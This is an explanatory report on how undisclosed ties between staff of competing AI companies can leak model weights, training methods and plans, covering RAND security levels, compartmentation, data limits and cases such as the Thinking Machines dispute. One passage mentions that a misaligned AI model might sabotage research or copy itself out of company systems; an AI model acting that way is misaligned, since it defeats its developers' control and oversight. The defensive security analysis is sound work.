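# Undisclosed ties between staff of competing AI companies and the leakage of secrets

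## Why undisclosed ties between AI companies are a security problem

The AI companies that develop frontier models compete hard but hire from the same small pool of researchers. As a result, people at rival companies date, share homes, invest in each other's ventures and recruit one another, and some do not tell their employers. Most of these relationships are probably harmless, but they concern security staff because someone with legitimate access to a company's secrets can pass them on without breaking into anything.

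Suppose two engineers, Ines and Tom, share a flat. Ines trains language models at one AI company, and Tom builds computing infrastructure at a competitor. They have been a couple for a year and have told neither employer. Ines sometimes takes late calls at the kitchen table about a training run. Tom does not ask about her work, and she has never deliberately told him anything about it.

Both are insiders. An insider is anyone with authorised access to a company's information, which takes in contractors, advisers and outside evaluators as well as employees. Their relationship is a tie: a personal, financial or professional relationship between an insider and a competitor, or someone who works for one. It puts each of them in a conflict of interest, because it could sway their judgement or loyalty, and the term applies whether or not it ever does. If confidential information begins to reach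 Tom's company by way of the flat, and Ines's employer does not know, the tie has become a covert information channel. (The "covert channel" of computer security is something else, a trick by which two programs signal to each other through a shared resource that nobody intended for communication, such as the timing of a processor's workload.)

The secrets that might pass between Ines and Tom range from very large files to single facts. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. They are too large to pass on in conversation, so Ines would have to copy the files. Training methods are the know-how for building a model, such as data mixtures, settings and experimental results. Some of that fits into a sentence, such as the news that a promising idea did not work. A company's roadmap is its unpublished plans,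 such as release dates, computing purchases and research priorities, and Tom might guess part of it from a cancelled holiday. Any of these can be a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means is misappropriation.

An outside attacker has to get past a company's defences before reaching any of this. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), insiders start with legitimate credentials and familiarity with the systems. Ines, for example, already has the passwords she needs.

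### Four cases that look alike from outside

Discussions of undisclosed ties tend not to distinguish between a tie with no leak, a careless leak, a deliberate leak to a competitor, and recruitment by a foreign state. Each calls for different evidence and a different response.

So far, Ines and Tom have a tie but have not leaked anything. Evidence of a tie is usually mundane, such as a shared address, a colleague's remark or a line on a disclosure form, and it shows only that the relationship exists. The sensible response is to get the tie disclosed and, if their work overlaps, to change what one of them can see. They may have broken a disclosure rule if their employers have one, but otherwise they may have done nothing wrong.

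Suppose Ines complains one evening that a new data mixture has wasted a month of computing time. Tom has learned something valuable to his company, and she has not noticed telling him. An investigator would find no unusual downloads, payment or motive, and quite possibly no trace at all. Punishing such slips does little except teach people to keep quiet about them. Better habits for working at home help more, as does compartmentation, which means dividing information so that each person sees only what their work requires. Carelessness can also leak secrets when there is no tie between companies' staff. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, through a packaging error that also exposed internal plans.

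Ines might deliberately leak secrets to a competitor by copying files for Tom to use, or by answering his technical questions in the hope of a job at his company. An investigator can look for searches outside her own projects, bulk copying, deleted messages, and matching material at Tom's company. Her employer would cut off her access, preserve the evidence and consider going to court. It would also want to know what Tom's managers did, since a company that asked for the material bears more responsibility than one that refused it.

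A foreign intelligence service may use the relationship itself as a means of recruitment. It could approach Tom with money or threats because of whom he lives with. The signs are secret contacts, unexplained payments or pressure on relatives, which a company will rarely see but a government may. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI developers lack the access to classified threat intelligence that governments have. An AI company that suspects recruitment by a foreign state should therefore bring in the authorities before it confronts anyone, and it should not treat foreign birth or family abroad as evidence.

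An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, listed corporate espionage teams and internal employees among the attackers that the company's security should withstand. It committed the company to controls against "basic insider risk" but placed sophisticated or state-compromised insiders out of scope. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but the distinction is understandable because measures that stop an opportunistic employee may do little against one with a government's help.

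These categories can overlap. US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China, a case that involved both commercial and national interests. A careless remark can also lead to a deliberate leak if Tom repeats it at work and his manager asks for more. But a company usually discovers only the tie at first, and it needs further evidence before it treats the matter as anything more than an undisclosed tie.

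### What a leak could do

When secrets leak, the most obvious loss is the owner's lead over its competitors. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps to itself, at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights are the product of that spending on computing, data and research. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) notes that in some cases a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

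Stolen training methods save a rival less than stolen weights, because it still has to pay for its own training run, but they can spare it months of failed experiments. A rival might well prefer methods anyway because they are harder to trace. If it served customers from a stolen model, the owner would have a chance of recognising it, but a good idea about data mixtures would look like the rival's own. Ties between AI companies will therefore probably leak mostly know-how and plans. Theft of weights is likely to be rarer but more damaging.

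Leaked plans could also speed up a race. If Tom lets slip to his managers that Ines's company will release a model in March, they may bring their own release forward and drop some weeks of safety testing to do it. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase "race to the bottom" for competition that leads companies to keep cutting safety precautions, quality standards or oversight to gain an advantage. But a leak could also slow the race, because a company that learns its rival is further behind than it had feared has less reason to hurry. It is unclear which happens more often.

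The most serious risk is that the weights reach someone who removes the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues observe that such people would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push AI companies to deploy their models safely. A rival AI company does face those pressures, so this harm would come mainly from leaks that spread further, to criminals or a state.

How much a thief would gain from a stolen model depends on what anyone can already download. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. By that estimate, someone who steals a model already on sale gains less than a year's head start in raw capability.

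Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that AI companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release, and that staff may work with versions that lack the usual safety filters. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that it was the first model the company publicly deemed too risky for general release. Delaney and colleagues expect the gap between internal and public models to widen if companies hold back systems that would help competitors do research faster. That would make internal models more attractive to steal, and insiders have access to them.

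### The case for letting people and ideas move

Some of what leaves a company does good elsewhere. If Ines tells Tom that a standard safety test misses one kind of bad behaviour, his company can fix its own testing, and the public is better off. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank the measures that would most improve AI security. Better sharing of threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons across AI companies, industry and government came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage. People who change employers carry such lessons with them. They also carry skills that help weaker companies compete, which limits how far any one company can pull ahead.

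The industry could not easily do without these connections. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes frontier AI as a single, tightly connected ecosystem, in which companies invest in one another, buy one another's services and rent from the same cloud providers. Google lost one prominent researcher to OpenAI and another to Anthropic within a month in 2026. An AI company that refused to employ anyone with a friend, a former colleague or a partner at a competitor would have few experienced people left to hire.

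This is a strong argument for tolerating ties but a much weaker one for hiding them. The experts gave high rankings to dedicated, trusted systems for sharing, in which a company decides what it gives away. The company makes no such decision when its staff talk privately at home, and someone can reveal the data mixture in the same conversation as a lesson about safety tests. However, formal systems are slower, and some findings matter for both safety and commercial advantage. A company that uses secrecy rules to withhold those findings may protect its lead but leave the public less safe.

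### What the public record contains

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025, although leading AI companies had suffered other breaches, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. No confirmed case appears to have become public since.

In 2026, a group gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's model Mythos by guessing its online location, according to a Bloomberg account relayed in techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*. The group used information about Anthropic's other models that had come out in a breach at Mercor, a company that makes training data, and access that one member had through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. Anthropic said that it was investigating. Using the model without permission is serious, but the account does not describe anyone copying the weights. The incident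 does show why the definition of an insider has to include contractors.

Distillation is also different from theft of weights. It means training one model to imitate the outputs of another, which requires accounts and a great many queries but no insider. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that six China-based firms had used it on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A competitor that catches up suddenly may have had help from an insider, but it may also have used distillation or had the same idea independently.

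There is more evidence about research secrets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) state in *Frontier AI Auditing* that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and they think it likely that many similar cases are not public. They base this judgement on what is known about the companies' security practices and on the difficulty of stopping sophisticated attackers, not on a count of cases. Because the judgement covers theft by any route, it does not show how often secrets pass between partners, housemates or friends.

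A theft might never become public. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. If the thief then runs the model in secret, with no outside users, there is a large chance that nobody ever discovers the theft, according to *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020); a thief who sells access is easier to catch. A company that does discover a theft may prefer to settle quietly because of how customers and investors might react. Some secrecy is also good practice, and Delaney and colleagues advise AI companies to give regulators the details of their insider-threat defences in a confidential annex, because a published version could guide a malicious insider.

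The absence of publicly known thefts of model weights is weak evidence that none has happened if many thefts stay secret. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a thief has taken a frontier model's weights, and that such a theft would have had a 30% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing of no theft should then lower the estimate from 20% to about 15%. If the chance of a theft becoming public were 90%, the estimate should fall to about 2%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why people who are reassured by the absence of known thefts must believe that thefts of weights nearly always become public.

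A lack of reported thefts is not evidence of hidden thefts either, because there would be at least as few reports if no thefts had occurred. Evidence for hidden thefts has to come from elsewhere, such as weak security at the companies concerned. Public reports are even less informative about leaks of training methods and roadmaps, because a remark at home leaves no log entry, whereas copying weights may. The company that benefits may never learn where its engineer's idea came from.

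## Deciding what to protect and limiting access to it

Before an AI company chooses its defences, it needs to know which of its secrets a thief would have to copy and which an insider can remember. Copying a model's weights takes time and uses a network, so the company can slow or block the transfer, but it can't do the same when an employee tells a secret to someone at home.

### Sorting secrets by size, lifetime and memory

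Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, and sending it over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours. If the company lets only one gigabyte a day leave the systems that hold the weights, the same transfer would take 1,000 days, or nearly three years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

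Source code is much smaller. The 500,000 lines of Claude Code that Anthropic accidentally released would come to about 20 megabytes, assuming 40 bytes a line. That is 2% of the daily allowance, and the same connection would send it in under two seconds. An engineer who has worked on that much code could not recite it, but will remember how it is organised and why.

Training methods vary more in length than any other kind of secret. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on 20 experts in security and AI for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study of how to protect the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They point out that one method may need tens of thousands of lines of code while another fits into a few sentences of ordinary conversation. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, sending out the weights would take 1,000 days, but the same limit would let through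 more than six million spoken sentences a day, at about 150 bytes each as text. Ines could also pass on a short method in conversation, without using the network.

Evaluation results, meaning a model's scores on tests of ability and safety, can fill a large spreadsheet, but often only one number matters to a rival. The roadmap is even smaller. The table compares the five kinds of secret, using round figures for illustration.

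| Secret | Size | Time to send at 100 megabits a second | How long it stays valuable | Can a person carry it in memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | Months, until other models catch up | No |
| Source code | 20 megabytes | Under 2 seconds | Months to years | Only the design |
| Training methods | A sentence to a few megabytes | Under a second | Weeks to years | Often |
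| Evaluation results | Kilobytes to megabytes | Under a second | Mostly until release | The main scores |
| Roadmap | A few pages | Under a second | Until the event or its announcement | Yes |

A secret loses its value when something better replaces it or someone else finds it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A method that halves a company's training costs is therefore worth roughly eight months of ordinary progress, or less if a rival finds it sooner. A release date has no value as a secret once the model is released, but a contract for computing capacity may reveal a company's intentions for years.

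Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an idea's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example of a valuable idea that is hard to defend is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The experts at their workshop thought an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Using a training method takes computing power, data and skilled engineers, all of which a rival AI company has and a criminal gang mostly lacks. The people best placed to benefit from a careless remark are therefore employees of rival companies, who include AI researchers' partners, housemates and former colleagues.

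Technical limits can protect weights but do little to protect ideas and plans. Keeping those secret depends mainly on how many people know them and how those people behave.

This makes it important not to label everything secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which ideas a company should keep secret, and they accept that publishing some of them may do more good. A sensible company would give each sensitive item an owner, a reason for secrecy and a date on which the secrecy lapses unless someone renews it. Without such dates, the number of restricted items only grows, and staff are likely to stop taking the labels seriously.

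### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well AI companies protect their models uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*, where they catalogued 38 ways to attack a company's weights and asked which attackers could carry out each. Each of the scale's five security levels (SLs) corresponds to an attacker of a certain strength. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions and apply the same levels to know-how.

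| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
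| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL3 covers both insiders and criminal gangs because stopping either takes a comparable investment, although the measures differ. If Ines copied files for Tom on her own initiative, SL3 should be enough to stop her. If a foreign intelligence service recruited her through Tom, the operation would fall under SL4 or SL5, even though her behavior would look the same to a colleague.

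No level guarantees security. An SL3 system can "likely" thwart its attackers, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. A company also doesn't need the same level for everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that it might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its know-how if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights.

Gekker and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that AI companies could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three, using their own money. They estimated that SL5 would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies. These are expert judgements, not measurements, and some of the people who made them disclose that they work for a firm that sells security assessments to AI companies. The reasoning about SL5 is still persuasive, because a private company has no counterintelligence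 service and much of the benefit of stopping a hostile state goes to the public rather than to the company that pays for it.

Work on SL5 has begun all the same. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements, published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Five years from the date of Gekker and colleagues' estimate would be the middle of 2031. The Task Force started in 2025 and is concentrating on whatever takes longest, such as buildings and specialised chips, but its target date still looks optimistic.

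Under the draft, a company at SL5 would train and run its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection, inside windowless rooms shielded against stray radio signals. Nobody could be in these rooms alone. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of the network where only tested and approved code can run. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge unsolved problems, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

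They have in mind a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If that forecast and the five-year estimate are both right, the models that most need SL5 will be built before it is ready.

The timetable is less discouraging for ties between staff of rival companies. SL3 is the level meant to protect against insiders, and a company that starts now could reach it in about a year.

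### Controls on weights

The simplest control is to give fewer people access. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so improperly in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft that year is 63% if 1,000 people have access and 5% if 50 do. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a company can greatly reduce its risk without knowing anything about anyone's private life.

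Reducing the number of people with access mostly means removing access that people no longer need. At SL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want administrators to receive special privileges for a stated task and a limited time, after which the privileges expire automatically. Outsiders can also easily ask how many people have each level of access. Delaney and colleagues include this number among the indicators that AI companies should report to regulators.

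RAND's SL2 benchmark already includes keeping weights on servers and off laptops. But *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own machines. The talk names no company, and the practice may have ended since. Any company where it continues falls short of SL2 in this respect and should fix that before spending money on more ambitious security measures.

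Two-person approval means nobody can copy or move the weights alone. A written rule is weak, because someone in a hurry will ignore it. Thiergart and colleagues want the system to enforce the rule, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person holds all of it. An insider then has to recruit an accomplice or deceive a colleague.

The protection depends on the two people judging independently. If Ines's usual approver is her best friend, or if both plan to join the same start-up, the second signature adds little. The American security standard that Thiergart and colleagues build on therefore suggests rotating approvers to reduce the risk of collusion. It would also help to check for close ties within the company when assigning approvers, which is a modest and fairly unintrusive use of the information staff disclose.

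Outbound data limits are the one control that gets stronger as models grow. The company sets the limit low enough that copying out the weights would take impractically long. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software and nobody has noticed the theft.

Limiting outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than all the data that has to leave for legitimate reasons, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. At six bytes a word, one gigabyte a day is about 170 million words, which is plenty for a research group reading a model's answers. But a public chatbot that sends 1,000 words a day to each of 100 million users puts out 600 gigabytes a day, and a limit high enough for that traffic would also let a terabyte through in under two days. A tight limit therefore suits models that a company uses only internally,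 while models sold to the public need other controls.

A tight limit also makes it harder to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Under the draft, any data above the limit would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible and have asked for better ideas.

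### Controls on ideas and plans

A company cannot cap how much information its staff pass on in conversation, so it has to limit what each person knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentation as the central principle for protecting know-how. They illustrate it with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a great deal of computing. Dr Chen, on another team, chooses training data and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on that data.

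Without compartmentation, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At SL2, her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary because Chen does not need the recipe itself. The SL2 approach relies on managers' good sense and requires very few resources.

At SL3, the company sets up formal compartments, each with a codeword, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone in the training compartment writes Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. At SL4, two people have to approve the summary, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and Chen's copy carries a mark unique to her.

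By SL5 the two teams work in separate secure buildings, and Chen does not know who is on the other team. Two researchers prepare her summary, a security officer reviews it, and it reaches her on a physical drive.

Compartmentation reduces how much one person can leak, but it doesn't make that person less likely to leak. If Chen shared a flat with Tom, compartmentation would mean she could tell him only what was in the summary. It would protect much less against leaks by the people who devised the recipe, because they need to know it and any of them could explain it over dinner.

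Compartmentation also allows a milder response when a tie comes to light. If Ines tells her employer about Tom, and her work is in a clearly defined compartment, her manager can see which projects overlap with Tom's and move her off one of them. In a company where everyone can read everything, the only way to limit her access is to remove her from research altogether. Staff have less reason to hide a relationship if they expect a mild response.

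Logs record who opened, copied or moved what. After a suspected leak, they can reduce the list of people to interview from hundreds to a handful, and they can clear someone as well as incriminate them. For that reason, nobody should be able to edit the logs, including the administrators whose actions they record. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend keeping the most important records on media that a computer can write to only once. But logs don't capture conversations, and software that searches them for suspicious patterns produces many false alarms.

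A company can also give each reader of a sensitive document a slightly different copy. If the text turns up at a competitor or in the press, the company can tell whose copy it was. That reader may not be the leaker, since they may have left the copy on a printer or lost control of an account. This method also can't trace information that someone passes on in conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further and include deliberate misinformation at SL4, such as a slightly altered training recipe that would identify its recipient if it appeared elsewhere. This seems risky in a research company, because a colleague might use the altered recipe in good faith and waste an expensive experiment. Harmless differences in wording would show whose copy had leaked without that danger.

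AI tools need the same restrictions as people. An internal coding assistant that can read every repository may reveal a compartment's contents to someone who only asked for help with a bug. Security staff at AI companies told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that they increasingly worry about this. The natural rule is to give an assistant no more access than the person using it has. Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models as possible insiders, because a misaligned model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

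Ines's late calls illustrate a risk of working from home. At SL3, the rules proposed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ban personal devices for AI research and require staff to lock away sensitive papers. At SL4, staff may connect only from approved office locations, and at SL5 nobody may work on protected ideas remotely. The SL5 list also includes living quarters on site, partly to limit unsupervised contact with outsiders. Few researchers with other job offers would accept that. Requiring staff to take calls about unreleased models in a closed room, with headphones on, would be less restrictive and would prevent much of the leakage between housemates.

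### What AI companies say they do

AI companies understandably publish only outlines of their security. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a level on the company's own scale, not RAND's. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, mentioned more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights, a list of approved software for staff computers, and limits on outbound data, which the company described as preliminary.

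The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security amid concern about foreign espionage. Under a policy of "information tenting", only staff admitted to a sensitive project could discuss it. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on offline computers, required fingerprint scans at certain doors and blocked outbound internet connections that lacked explicit approval.

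The measures Anthropic described mostly protect weights, whereas OpenAI's tenting, a form of compartmentation, protects ideas. This difference may reflect what each company chose to discuss more than what it does. Both accounts date from 2025, and neither gives the number of people who could still access the weights, which would be one of the most informative figures. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head as contributors, so both companies have at least engaged with the harder requirements, though neither necessarily endorses them.

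Outside pressure for detail is growing slowly. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but note that most risk management is still voluntary. Delaney and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to describe how they manage risks from internal use and to follow their stated plans, but set no minimum standard for those plans. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies that sign it must protect against insider threats and describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office, so EU regulators may learn much more than the public does.

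### The cost of compartmentation

Research depends on people hearing about things they did not know to ask for. If only Ines's compartment knows that her data mixture failed, another team may spend its own month of computing on the same mistake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the SL5 rule against belonging to two top compartments at once is especially hard on AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

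Their experts argued about whether strict security was worth the expense more than about almost anything else. Neither side generally denied the expense or the threat. The answer depends on how much a particular company's secrets are worth, and to whom.

Compartmentation may harm safety review more than research. A reviewer can test a finished model for dangerous behaviour without knowing how the company made it. But if the model behaves oddly, the cause may be the training data or a reward that encouraged the wrong thing, and a compartment hides both. Outside evaluators are worse off because they usually see less to begin with. Compartmentation also means fewer employees could notice and report a team that is cutting corners. A company could use security as a pretext for keeping evidence from its critics.

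One remedy is to give a few safety reviewers access across compartments. They could request more access, and a senior person outside the project would settle any refusals. But these reviewers would know more than almost anyone else, so a tie between one of them and a competitor would pose a greater risk than most. The arrangement is still worthwhile at SL3, where a company can log the reviewers' access and ask them to disclose their ties. At SL5, the ban on belonging to several compartments would rule it out, so the company would need a separate reviewer inside each one.

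Most training methods probably do not justify security beyond SL3. If rivals will find a method within weeks, staff need to do little more than be discreet about it, because the burden of restricting access would last longer than the method's value. Stricter measures make sense for the few ideas that could keep a company ahead for years, provided that someone responsible for safety can still see those ideas.

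## Identifying the ties through which information can pass

Restricting access reduces how much any one person can leak, but a company still has to identify the relationships through which the remaining information could reach a competitor. Financial and commercial ties between AI companies are the best documented, because dealings with investors, banks and suppliers produce contracts and filings, which romantic relationships mostly do not. The table lists the main kinds of ties, except those to foreign intelligence services, which call for vetting.

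| Tie | What could pass along it | Who probably knows of it | Public evidence at AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner, relative or housemate | Plans, results, short methods | The people concerned, their friends, some colleagues | One disputed case, with no reported leak through the relationship |
| Job talks with a competitor | Methods and plans, in both directions | The candidate and the recruiter | Talks that the hiring company announced |
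| Former colleagues | Methods, plans, who is good at what | Anyone who reads a CV | Many reported moves and several lawsuits |
| Equity in a former employer | Nothing by itself, but it can supply a motive | The former employer and a broker | Little |
| Side work or an advisory role | Methods and plans | Whoever pays for it | Little |
| Contractor or data supplier serving several AI companies | Training data, test questions, a model's weak points | The supplier's managers | One breach with known consequences |
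| Outside evaluator with friends at AI companies | Test results, unreleased abilities | The evaluator and the friends | Mostly arguments about bias |
| Shared investor, director, bank or cloud provider | Finances, plans, computing purchases | Usually both companies | Plenty |

### Partners, relatives and housemates

People who live together pick up information without discussing work, for example when a laptop stays open on the table or a photograph of a whiteboard syncs to a shared album. Tom might infer from Ines's working hours alone when a training run has started and whether it is going badly. A brother in another city would learn only what Ines chose to tell him. Sharing a home therefore probably matters more than being related for careless leaks. The brother may be the greater risk for deliberate leaks, where shared money and loyalty matter more.

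Neither employer can easily discover that Ines and Tom live together. Each company has only its own employee's address on file, so the companies would have to compare personnel records to notice the match, which competitors should not do. In practice, a company learns of such a tie from the couple or from gossip. Gossip is a much worse source because it is often wrong and tends to focus on people whose private lives attract comment.

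### The Thinking Machines dispute

A dispute at Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026 involved both a workplace relationship and an alleged leak, although none of the published accounts connects the two. The start-up is run by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that the company raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, had also come from OpenAI.

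On 14 January Murati announced that Zoph had left. The same day OpenAI announced that it had hired him and two other members of the founding team. The Information reported, citing an unnamed source, that Murati told employees he had been dismissed for "unethical conduct".

The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report in which unnamed sources said that Murati had learned the previous summer that Zoph was dating a junior colleague who did not report to him. According to them, he denied it at first, but he and the colleague later confirmed it. The colleague reportedly left the startup and returned to OpenAI. The sources also said that Murati had concerns about Zoph's productivity.

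Separately, a source close to Thinking Machines told WIRED that Zoph had shared confidential company information with competitors. In the passage Siegler quotes, WIRED reports that it could not verify this with Zoph, who did not immediately respond.

Zoph told the *Journal* that the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving". He said it had never cited performance or unethical conduct to him as the reason, and called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory". He also said he had worked on several projects during the period in question. His statement is about why he was dismissed, so it does not cover in detail what the source told WIRED.

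In a memo to staff, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote about the reported "unethical reasons" for the firing: "We do not share these concerns." According to the memo, which Kahn and Goldman quote from a Bloomberg report, Zoph told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and she fired him on the Wednesday. The *Journal*'s sources described a contentious meeting two days before the firing, at which Zoph and two others asked for him to have more power over decisions. Both accounts may describe the same conversation.

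This is thin evidence of a leak. The allegation rests on one anonymous source close to a company that had just lost three senior people. The reply comes from the company that had just hired them, and in it Simo did not say whether OpenAI had looked into the matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* suggested that OpenAI would be the "obvious candidate" to have received the information, because Zoph was going there. But WIRED's source, as quoted, spoke only of "competitors", and a new job shows where information could have gone without showing that any went there.

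The relationship was not a tie to a competitor while both people worked at Thinking Machines. It could have become one when the colleague rejoined OpenAI, but The Independent does not report whether it was continuing by then. For anyone who keeps a record of ties, this means a job change can turn a relationship inside one company into one between two.

The hiring talks are the tie with the best evidence. Simo said publicly that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks". If so, OpenAI was discussing jobs with senior people at a competitor while they still had access to the competitor's secrets. Such talks are lawful and normal, and there is no claim in these accounts that secrets came up. Still, the talks may have mattered more for security than the more private parts of the story.

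### Job talks and former colleagues

In a job interview, candidates describe their work to someone who could profit from knowing about it, and they want to impress. Even an innocent question, such as what went wrong in the largest training run they have managed, can lead them to reveal something their current employer considers secret. That employer usually doesn't know the interview is taking place.

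Job interviews can also leak the hiring company's secrets. A recruiter may describe an unannounced project to make a job attractive, and a candidate who declines the offer takes that knowledge back to a competitor. Companies should worry about this as much as about what their own staff reveal when they interview elsewhere.

When someone changes companies, every friend at the old company becomes a tie. Kahn and Goldman name six people who left Thinking Machines, or were about to, between late 2025 and mid-January 2026. Four were going to OpenAI, where at least three of them had worked before, and one had gone to Meta. Meta had also hired a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist. These examples can't be used to estimate turnover rates because they include only moves that journalists noticed, and journalists notice founders far more than they notice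 ordinary engineers.

A departure does not suggest disloyalty either. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that money was the main reason for the moves from Thinking Machines. Established companies could also offer more computing power and the prospect of selling shares sooner.

People sometimes go back to the company they left. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, alleging a coordinated scheme to take secrets about consumer hardware, according to Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*. In August Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, as Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports. In October OpenAI told the court that an employee who had come from Apple and returned there after six months had sent more than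 100 confidential files to personal accounts. Apple replied that it could not find any confidential OpenAI information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026) notes that the court had made no findings on either side's statements.

A company cannot usefully list every friendship between its staff and their former colleagues at a competitor. If 200 people have moved between two companies in three years, and each keeps in touch with five former colleagues, that makes 1,000 ties between just those two companies, nearly all harmless. It makes more sense to accept these friendships as normal and record only the ties that involve a shared home, money, or current work on the same problem.

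### Equity, side work and advice

Someone who moves from one AI company to another may keep shares in the first. The shares give the holder a reason to want the old employer to do well, though they are not a channel for information. This motive is often weaker than it looks. An engineer with $2 million of shares in a former employer would gain only $2,000 by leaking a training method that raised the company's value by 0.1%, and would risk their career. The motive can be stronger when the former employer is a small start-up, because one good idea might double its value.

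The old employer knows who still holds its shares because it keeps the register, but the new employer knows only if it asks. A stock market listing makes this tie easier to remove, because the holder can eventually sell. A listing also makes such ties more common. Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, employees of any competitor have been able to buy its shares through an ordinary broker. A tip about an unreleased model can now be inside information under securities law as well as a trade secret.

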